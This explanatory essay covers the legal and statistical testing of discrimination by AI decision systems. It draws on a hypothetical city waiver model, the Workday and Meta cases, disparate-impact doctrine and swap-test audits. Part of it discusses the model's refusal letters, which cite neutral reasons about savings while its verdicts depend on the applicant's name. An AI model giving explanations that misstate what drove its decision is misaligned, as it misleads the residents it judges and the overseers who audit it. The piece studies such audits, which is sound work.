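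The resident has a good answer. Under the Massachusetts law, a woman with the same service record as a man would have had the same priority. The waiver system treats the same household differently when the name changes, so a city that knowingly keeps it is doing more than tolerating the side effects of a neutral rule.

It is unclear whether a court would accept this. Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026), in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, think that a system that recreates racial categories from other information would probably not count as classifying people by race, because the Supreme Court defines classification so formally. Their example is a lending model that learns from where people shop and bank. A name is a more direct cue than a shopping habit, but less direct than a box marked "race".

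The city would also have to be careful how it fixed the problem. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic ones. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for the mostly white firefighters who sued, because New Haven lacked strong evidence that keeping the results would have made it liable. Raising the scores of everyone with name B might invite a similar claim. Removing names from the files before the model reads them would not, because it treats everyone alike.

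A rule that depends on what officials know also gives the city a reason not to test. If it never commissions an audit, its officials can keep signing the letters in good faith. This is a serious weakness in any account of pretext that requires a guilty mind, and a strong argument for making the city test first.

### Companies that build the systems

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, the owner of Facebook, over a tool that helped advertisers choose who would see their housing advertisements. The complaint alleged that Meta had "intentionally discriminated on the basis of race" in how it designed and used its algorithms. According to *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, these algorithms disproportionately showed Black users advertisements for homes in mostly Black areas and white users advertisements for homes in mostly white areas.

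The allegation sensibly places the intent with the engineers and managers who decide what information an algorithm uses and what it should maximise, and who leave emails and design documents that a court can read. But Meta settled almost at once, so no court ruled on whether the allegation was enough. It agreed to add a second system that adjusts who sees an advertisement until the audience looks more like the whole eligible population. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, according to Kim and Eisler's *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (2026).

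An intent claim is easier to prove when someone has written the forbidden factor into the software. Kim and Eisler mention iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a federal claim that its software automatically rejected applicants because of their age. The waiver model has no such rule.

Claims of intent have so far failed in the main American case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a disabled Black man over 40, applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In 2023 he sued Workday instead of the employers. Chang reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but allowed the claims about disproportionate effects to continue, on the theory that employers had made Workday their agent by delegating part of their hiring to it. In her view, the software was participating in decisions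 and not just applying the employers' criteria "in a rote way".

Like the city's letters, Workday's defence cites a neutral principle, in this case for a whole product. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) quotes a spokesperson saying that the company's technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". The software may have no field for race, but that would not show that its scores stay the same when a name or a college changes.

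In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed people over 40 to join the case as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 she largely refused to dismiss the newer claims under Californian and disability law. The applicants asked in September to bring a class action over race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked her to break up the age group. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), which relies partly on Reuters, reports that she has not yet ruled. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) puts the hearing on 9 March 2027.

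In its filings, Workday disputes that it decided anything. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday argues that each customer chooses which features to switch on, that recruiters decide whom to reject, and that there is no evidence the software scored most of the 15,000. Workday adds that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. If that is accurate, Workday can fairly object to using the rejections as proof that the software caused them. The comparison would be of little help in judging what happens to a file that the software does score, which a swap test could examine directly.

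A similar claim against the developer of the waiver model would depend on how the city acquired it. Chang would treat a vendor as an agent if its product effectively makes the decision, even when an official approves each result with little thought. A company that sold the city a finished waiver-screening system could be an agent in this sense. If the city downloaded an open-weight model and wrote the instructions itself, Chang would hold the city responsible and not the model's publisher.

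### Claims that need no motive

Mobley's surviving claims rely on disparate impact, the rule that a neutral practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects. The Supreme Court read this rule into Title VII in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991. Once the plaintiff identifies a practice that produces a disparity between groups, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused to adopt.

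Kim and Eisler argue that this law suits algorithms better than the human decision-makers it was written for. They point out that human judgement was always opaque, and that the court in *Griggs* dealt with this by looking at results. Thousands of managers using their own discretion may have no common practice for a plaintiff to challenge. A huge sex-discrimination case against Wal-Mart failed for this reason in 2011. An algorithm is a single process that anyone with access can run again on altered inputs. If a company cannot explain its own model, it will also struggle to show that the model is necessary.

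If the same rule covered the waiver, much of it would favour the resident, and nobody would have to decide whether the letter was a lie. The city could not show that it must see names to judge need, and hiding them is an obvious alternative.

Proving the disparity might be harder than Kim and Eisler suggest. Federal employment guidance has long used the rule of thumb that one group's success rate should be at least four-fifths of another's. The grant rate for name B is about 95 per cent of the rate for name A, well above that threshold, even though the difference is statistically significant.

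The auditor's rates also come from the same files with different names, whereas real households differ in need. Suppose residents with names like B are poorer on average, and 70 per cent of them would get a waiver if the name had no effect. If the name lowers their rate by 3 points, 67 per cent still get one, which is a higher rate than for residents with names like A. A report of outcomes by ethnic group, which Kim and Eisler want the law to require, would therefore make the system appear to favour the group it penalises. They also propose letting testers send in artificial applications, which would reveal the penalty.

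They also say that an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, "weighted the same way", which overlooks systems that weight savings differently under different names. They are more persuasive about randomness. A language model's individual answers vary, but the pattern across many files can be stable enough to test.

Kim and Eisler think there are few successful cases mainly because applicants lack information. Applicants seldom know that an algorithm assessed them and cannot see how it treated anyone else. *Mobley* supports this. Workday says the applicants' own expert could not analyse age because the data they obtained did not include it.

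Banks and colleagues are less confident in the law. They agree that disparate impact is the main way to challenge discrimination by AI, and they call the alternative, proving intent, "unworkable, if not incoherent" for such systems. But they describe the doctrine's statutory foundations as "rickety" and fear that the Supreme Court will come to treat any attention to racial outcomes as unconstitutional.

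The federal government has already withdrawn most of its support for disparate-impact liability. An executive order of April 2025 required agencies to eliminate it as far as possible. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed this liability from its rules under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. In June 2026 the department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that federal guidance on disparate impact in employment was unconstitutional, and that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not create disparate-impact liability.

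None of this repeals Title VII, and private plaintiffs such as Mobley can still sue under it. Kim and Eisler note that a later administration can reverse the legal opinions. Some states also have their own rules. Illinois, for example, forbids employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

The retreat matters more to the resident than to Mobley, because she is not applying for a job. Title VI would apply to the city if its water programme receives federal money, but the Supreme Court held in 2001 that private citizens cannot sue under it for disparate impact. She would have to rely on a federal agency, but the agencies have orders not to pursue such cases. The Constitution requires proof of discriminatory purpose, so unless her state has a law on discriminatory effects in public services, she would have to prove that the city meant to discriminate. Her best evidence might be that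 the city read the auditor's table and kept the system running.

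## What can a swap test prove about a system and about one person's case?

The city's lawyer could respond to the auditor's table by pointing out that language models sometimes change their verdicts even when the file stays the same. A judge would need to know how often that happens before deciding what the table proves.

### How many of the 55 refusals the name decided

Suppose the auditor runs each of the 1,000 files twice under the same name and gets opposite verdicts for 50 of them. In 25 cases only the first run grants the waiver, and in the other 25 only the second does. If the system is equally unstable when the name changes, instability accounts for all 25 pairs in which only name B got the waiver and about 25 of the 55 in which only name A did, leaving about 30 that reflect the name.

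The model refused 375 applications under name B. It granted about one in seven of these under name A, but nearly half of those reversals might also have happened if the model had been rerun with name B. That leaves 30 refusals that the name decided, so a resident who knows only that hers was one of the 375 has an 8 per cent chance that her name decided the case.

If the auditor swaps the name on this resident's own file and the refusal becomes a grant, she is one of the 55. The chance that her name determined the outcome is then 30 in 55, or about 55 per cent.

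Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely than not to be true, so 8 per cent is far too low and 55 per cent is just enough. American courts have used similar arithmetic in drug cases. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects to show that it had more than doubled the risk. By that standard, name B would have to raise the refusal rate from 34.5 per cent to over 69 per cent before the table alone could prove one resident's case. Few systems are likely to show an effect that large, so she will nearly always need someone to swap the name on her own file. The overall figures could still help her in other ways, such as shifting the burden of proof to the city under European law.

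These calculations assume that noise favours A as often as B. That must be roughly true when both runs use the same name, because the order of the runs is arbitrary. It might not be true across names if the model is less stable under one of them, so the auditor should rerun cases under both.

They also assume that the name never helps B. If it had helped B in 10 of the 25 pairs that went B's way, noise would account for only 15 pairs on each side, and 40 of the 55 would reflect the name. So if the noise is symmetric, at least 30 of the 55 reflect the name. The reruns can help check this too, because noise of 15 pairs each way would flip 30 verdicts in the reruns instead of 50.

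The 55 per cent also assumes that each of the 30 files would always win under A and always lose under B. Suppose instead that the name affected 60 files less strongly, so that each won three times in four under A and one time in four under B. The gap in grant rates and the 8 per cent would stay the same, but the 55 per cent would fall to about 41. A single flip would be weaker evidence because such a file sometimes loses under A as well. The auditor could tell the two situations apart, since the reruns would flip about 65 verdicts in the second.

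The sample size adds more uncertainty. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap in grant rates is 1.3 to 4.7 points, so the 30 could be anywhere from 13 to 47, and the 8 per cent could be anywhere from about 3 to 13 per cent.

### Running one file many times

An auditor studying one resident's case can avoid most of these assumptions by running her file repeatedly. The next table shows three imaginary residents, with 20 runs of each file under each name.

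| Resident | Grants under name A | Grants under name B | Share of refusals under B due to the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 100 per cent |
| Second | 18 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 88 per cent |
| Third | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0 |

The last column compares refusals. The model refuses the second resident 16 times under name B and twice under name A, so about 14 of the 16 refusals would not have happened under name A. This again assumes that name B never helps the resident.

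Any of the three could have produced the flipped pair in the auditor's original table. The first has a very strong claim that her name decided the case. The third has no evidence that hers did, but she can complain that the city decided her case by chance and described the result as a judgement about her savings.

A model that grants 18 times out of 20 might have a true grant rate anywhere from about 70 to 97 per cent. More runs would narrow this range. At the average price Arcuschin and colleagues paid, 40 runs would cost about six cents.

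The auditor should run the model at the temperature the city uses, since the resident was judged at that setting. Temperature controls how randomly the model chooses words. Setting it to zero, as the city might suggest, makes repeated answers more alike but can hide how close a decision was. If the model gives "Granted" a probability of 51 per cent under name A and 49 per cent under name B, then at zero temperature it should grant every time under A and refuse every time under B. The name would decide every verdict on that file, although it changed the probability by only two percentage points.

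### Edits that should change nothing

Reruns measure how often verdicts change on identical input, but a name swap changes the input, and some models are sensitive to almost any change.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested this by having four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Across three runs of the same text, verdicts differed in 3.9 per cent of cases for GPT-4.1 and 13.4 per cent for DeepSeek V3, with the other two models in between. Trivial edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts on average.

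Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the effect of trivial edits as mostly noise, which is reasonable for the average but not for GPT-4.1. Trivial edits changed 7.3 per cent of its verdicts, nearly twice its rate of disagreement across reruns. An auditor who compared GPT-4.1's name swaps only with its reruns could therefore attribute verdict changes to a name when a trivial edit, such as changing the weather, would also have caused them.

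Changing the point of view had a much larger effect. When another model retold the dispute in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's jargon, 24.3 per cent of verdicts changed. The researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, which could explain some of the changes. But if the waiver model behaved similarly, it could matter whether a resident wrote "I lost my hours" or a caseworker wrote "she lost her hours". A system unaffected by names could then treat two groups differently because one group applied through caseworkers more often.

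In one dispute, a man asked whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tended to make her anxious. Three of the four models blamed nobody. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here," three of the four blamed him. DeepSeek explained that he should have respected her autonomy, but she had the same autonomy in the original version.

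His confidence might be evidence of his attitude, so the new verdict is not necessarily a mistake. No demographic detail changed, but the explanation has the same defect as the waiver letters because it cites a principle that applies equally to both versions.

Text irrelevant to the case can also change a verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (Shaw, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting short stories before moral choices, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. The stories were pleasant (a picnic), unpleasant (a foul smell) or neutral (getting ready for work). In Llama 3.2 3B, a small Meta model, unpleasant stories reduced the probability of the moral choice by over 30 per cent on average, even when the right answer was clear. The effects on GPT-4.1 were weaker and often not significant.

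The 30 per cent figure compares an unpleasant story with no story. Pleasant and neutral stories also made Llama less likely to choose the moral action, so much of the fall came from adding any story. Compared with a neutral story, the largest average fall among the four models was just over 10 per cent. Without the neutral stories, the researchers would have greatly overestimated the effect of unpleasantness.

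A similar caution applies to hiring. In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models ranking job applicants could be about as sensitive to non-demographic edits as to changes of race or gender. They suggest that some apparent unfairness may come from general brittleness.

Besides changing the application number, the waiver auditor should therefore replace name A with another name from the same ethnic group, to see how many verdicts flip from a name change alone. If this control flipped 75 verdicts and the original swap flipped 80, the auditor would have little reason to think that ethnicity caused most of the flips.

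The direction of the flips needs the same check. If flips between two names from the same group also split 55 to 25, the system may be responding to something about one of the names.

### Comparing explanations with the wrong baseline

Noise can also mislead someone auditing the letters. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (Veldanda, 2026) studied whether models explain the same decision equally well to different people. Each prompt stated the decision, such as a rejected loan, and five models only had to explain it. The two prompts in each of the 400 pairs differed only in a demographic detail. The study reported significant disparities on all eight of its measures, which included length, tone and hedging, with p-values below 10⁻⁶².

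Those p-values are much weaker evidence of a difference between groups than they look. For each pair, Veldanda took the absolute difference between the two explanations, which ignores which group scored higher, and tested whether the typical difference was above zero. If a model writes 80 words for group A and 95 for group B in one case, then 95 for A and 80 for B in the next, neither group gets longer explanations on average, but the absolute difference is 15 words both times. Because absolute differences are never negative, any ordinary variation in wording would produce a significant result in a large enough sample.

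A better baseline would be the difference between two letters written under the same name, or under two names from the same group. The test would then measure whether letters to A and B differ more than two letters to A do.

Veldanda also reports signed differences, which show who did better, and these are far less striking. Four of the 25 in the study's table are significant at the 5 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about one. Women got longer explanations with more distinct reasons than men. Muslims got explanations with fewer distinct reasons than Christians, at a slightly higher reading level, though this comparison rests on only 40 pairs. None of the differences by race was significant.

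The question still matters because a resident whose letter gives one vague reason has less to contest than a neighbour whose letter gives three specific ones, even if the city refused both.

### What a name carries

Even a well-controlled swap test shows only that the name changed the verdicts, not which of the name's associations the model responded to. Names can suggest social class, region and age as well as ethnicity. Veldanda adds that some names are more common than others in training text, so a model might treat an unfamiliar name differently whatever group the name suggests.

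The waiver auditor used one name for each group, so her result strictly concerns those two names. She could learn more by testing many names per group that vary in class and rarity. If working-class names from A's group did as badly as name B, class would be a likely explanation. If rare names from A's group did, the cause might be unfamiliarity.

An auditor should also check that the model associates the names with the groups she intends. Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, did this with applications from 801 people for teaching jobs in Texas. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four racial groups and two genders, changing the names and pronouns to match. They asked the models to identify each applicant's race and gender. The answers matched the intended race and gender over 90 per cent of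 the time in most cases, and the exceptions were mainly weaker models that gave no usable answer. The models rated women and minority applicants moderately higher.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) found names to be a much weaker cue. They gave models a user's first name and asked them to classify the user as Black, White or unknown. With names associated with Black Americans, GPT-5.2 answered "Black" 9 to 36 per cent of the time, depending on the list of names, and Llama 3.1 8B did so 5 to 11 per cent of the time.

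The difference probably comes from the test materials. Gaebler and colleagues used full names chosen for their strong association with one group, while Tonneau and colleagues used only first names and let the model answer "unknown". An auditor who used names only weakly associated with a group could pass a system that would penalise residents whenever it recognised their group.

### Whether anyone can change only race

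Some critics, including the legal scholar Kohler-Hausmann (2019), reject the swap test's assumption that an auditor can change a person's race and leave everything else the same. The title of her paper, *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy puts on white make-up to see how New York treats him as a white man. Audit studies follow the same logic when they change a signal of race and keep the credentials the same.

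Kohler-Hausmann argues that this logic misunderstands race. On the social constructivist theory, which she says most academics and judges accept, racial categories are products of history, including slavery, segregation and unequal access to housing and jobs. Skin colour and names matter only because that history gave them meaning. They also affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two candidates with the same credentials but different skin colour or names differ in more than race. On this view, nobody can measure the effect of race alone.

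She also argues that discrimination is what philosophers call a thick ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an action, like "cowardly" or "brutal". Calling a decision discriminatory therefore requires a view about what a society's racial categories consist of and what is fair given those categories, and no experiment can supply that view.

She still accepts that audit studies can produce evidence of discrimination. They persuade people because most of us believe that members of different groups with the same credentials should get the same treatment, and the studies show that they don't get it.

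Defenders of audit studies have several replies. The statisticians Greiner and Rubin proposed studying the effect of perceived race, which an experimenter can change even though a person's race is fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference research and question whether an effect of perceived race is the same as "disparate treatment", the legal term for treating someone differently because of race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026), which concerns educational testing, describes two other proposals. One breaks race into factors that someone could change, such as education and economic status. The other has researchers change a signal that reliably tracks race, which is close to what the waiver auditor did.

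Gaebler and colleagues defend the method with a modest claim. They assume that two otherwise identical people from different groups should receive similar decisions, and treat a difference as evidence of improper discrimination. They do not answer Kohler-Hausmann directly, but their assumption is close to the moral conviction that she thinks gives audit studies their force.

Part of the objection is weaker for the waiver system, because the auditor is editing a text file and can change the name while leaving every other word the same. Whether the verdict changed with the name does not depend on what race is. The dispute is about whether a verdict that changed because of the name also changed because of race.

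Kohler-Hausmann's account can help the resident with that step. The city wouldn't show that the decision was neutral by saying that the model reacted to the poverty it associates with name B and not to ethnicity, if that association is part of what the ethnic category means there. Her point about interpretation also fits the two waiver letters, since the model treated the same $900 as rent money under one name and as spare cash under the other.

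Passing the swap test doesn't settle whether a system is fair. Two households with $900 each may not be equally secure if one belongs to a group whose relatives have less money to lend, yet a system that treated their files identically would pass the test.

### Passing on one cue and failing on another

A system that ignores names may still respond to other signs that a person belongs to the same group. Tonneau and colleagues compared four cues: first names, explicit labels, African American English and the user's earlier conversations with a chatbot. Three models answered questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to ask for and whether an employer or landlord had broken the law. The right answers did not depend on race or gender.

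The choice of cue often changed the conclusion. In eight of the nine combinations of three models and three topics, the model favoured Black users under one cue and White users under another. An audit using a single cue would have differed from the majority of cues on the direction of the racial gap in 32 per cent of cases. Results based on names rarely differed from the majority, while those based on dialect did so in six of the nine combinations.

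Many of these gaps were small, but with 14.8 million prompts, even slight differences in opposite directions could be reliable. Results were usually close to equal across names. That does not show that a city treats residents equally when they write in a different dialect.

A model can also respond to a cue without connecting it to any group. OLMo 2 7B, a small open model, never identified users as Black from their dialect, yet dialect affected its answers more than it affected the other models'. It may have been reacting to grammar or formality. The resident would be no better off if so, but training the model to ignore race might not help her.

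Swap tests that use explicit labels can miss bias, since Shafiei and colleagues found that most models were fairer when given a label than when they had to infer a person's identity.

Removing names has the opposite problem, because a system that never sees a name will pass every name swap. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of details that remain in anonymous résumés. They wrote 100 résumés for jobs in Singapore and made 4,000 versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Tamil where another listed Mandarin, or baking where another listed building computers.

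The tested models could usually identify an applicant's ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities. When 18 models judged the résumés, they tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Asking the models for an explanation did not consistently make the results fairer, and sometimes made them less fair.

A preference for Mandarin might not be pure ethnic bias, since an extra language can be useful at work, although Tan and colleagues excluded jobs that required a particular language. The same problem would arise in the waiver system, where applications might still mention a mosque, a neighbourhood or a relative abroad even if the city removed names. Gaebler and colleagues found that models could still infer race and gender from teaching applications after the researchers removed names and pronouns.

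### How long a result lasts

A swap test describes one model with one set of instructions, and changing either can change the verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system message, where deployers usually put standing instructions. On 100 unedited disputes, this changed 39 per cent of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11 per cent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Asking for the explanation first changed 21 and 13 per cent respectively. On a larger set that included edited disputes, 19.4 per cent of four reasoning models' verdicts changed when the set-up changed.

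Differences between groups can be more stable than individual verdicts. Gaebler and colleagues reworded their hiring instructions, removed the interviews and moved the job to a mostly White school district, and GPT-3.5 still gave women and minority applicants moderately higher scores. But Karvonen and Marks created large racial gaps by adding details about an employer, so the city can't assume its result would hold under a new prompt. Gaebler and colleagues recommend auditing each use separately.

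A result about one person's case will probably go out of date sooner than a result about the system. If the city rewrites its instructions in June, a swap test in July may show how the new system treats the resident's file, but it cannot show why the old system refused her in May. The city would need to keep the exact instructions, settings and model version for as long as residents can appeal. If the developer has withdrawn that version, nobody can run the test.

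Even with the same version, the auditor may be unable to repeat the original run. Some systems let users fix a seed, a number that determines the random choices, but Tonneau and colleagues could not do this for GPT-5.2 through OpenAI's programming interface. Repeated runs of such a model can estimate how likely it is that the name decided the resident's case, but they cannot reproduce the original refusal.

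### Which further test closes which gap

Each row of the next table lists a result that a swap test can establish, a stronger claim that does not follow from it, and the work needed to support that claim.

| The swap test supports | It does not establish | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Name A received more waivers than name B on the same files | The name decided this resident's case | Many runs of her file under both names, on the version that refused her |
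| Verdicts changed when the name changed | The name caused all of those changes | Reruns of unchanged files and swaps of the application number |
| These two names led to different results | Ethnicity explains the difference | Several names per group, varied by class, region and rarity |
| Changing names made little difference | The system treats the groups alike | Swaps of labels, dialect, languages and neighbourhoods, with a check that the model recognises each cue |
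| The tested version had a gap, or had none | The current version is the same | A new test after every change to the model, instructions or settings |
| The name changed verdicts and neither letter mentioned it | Someone meant to hide the reason | Evidence about the people involved, such as instructions, emails and what they knew |
| Files with the same facts received different verdicts | Treating all such files alike would be fair | A public argument about what the city owes its residents, which no test can replace |
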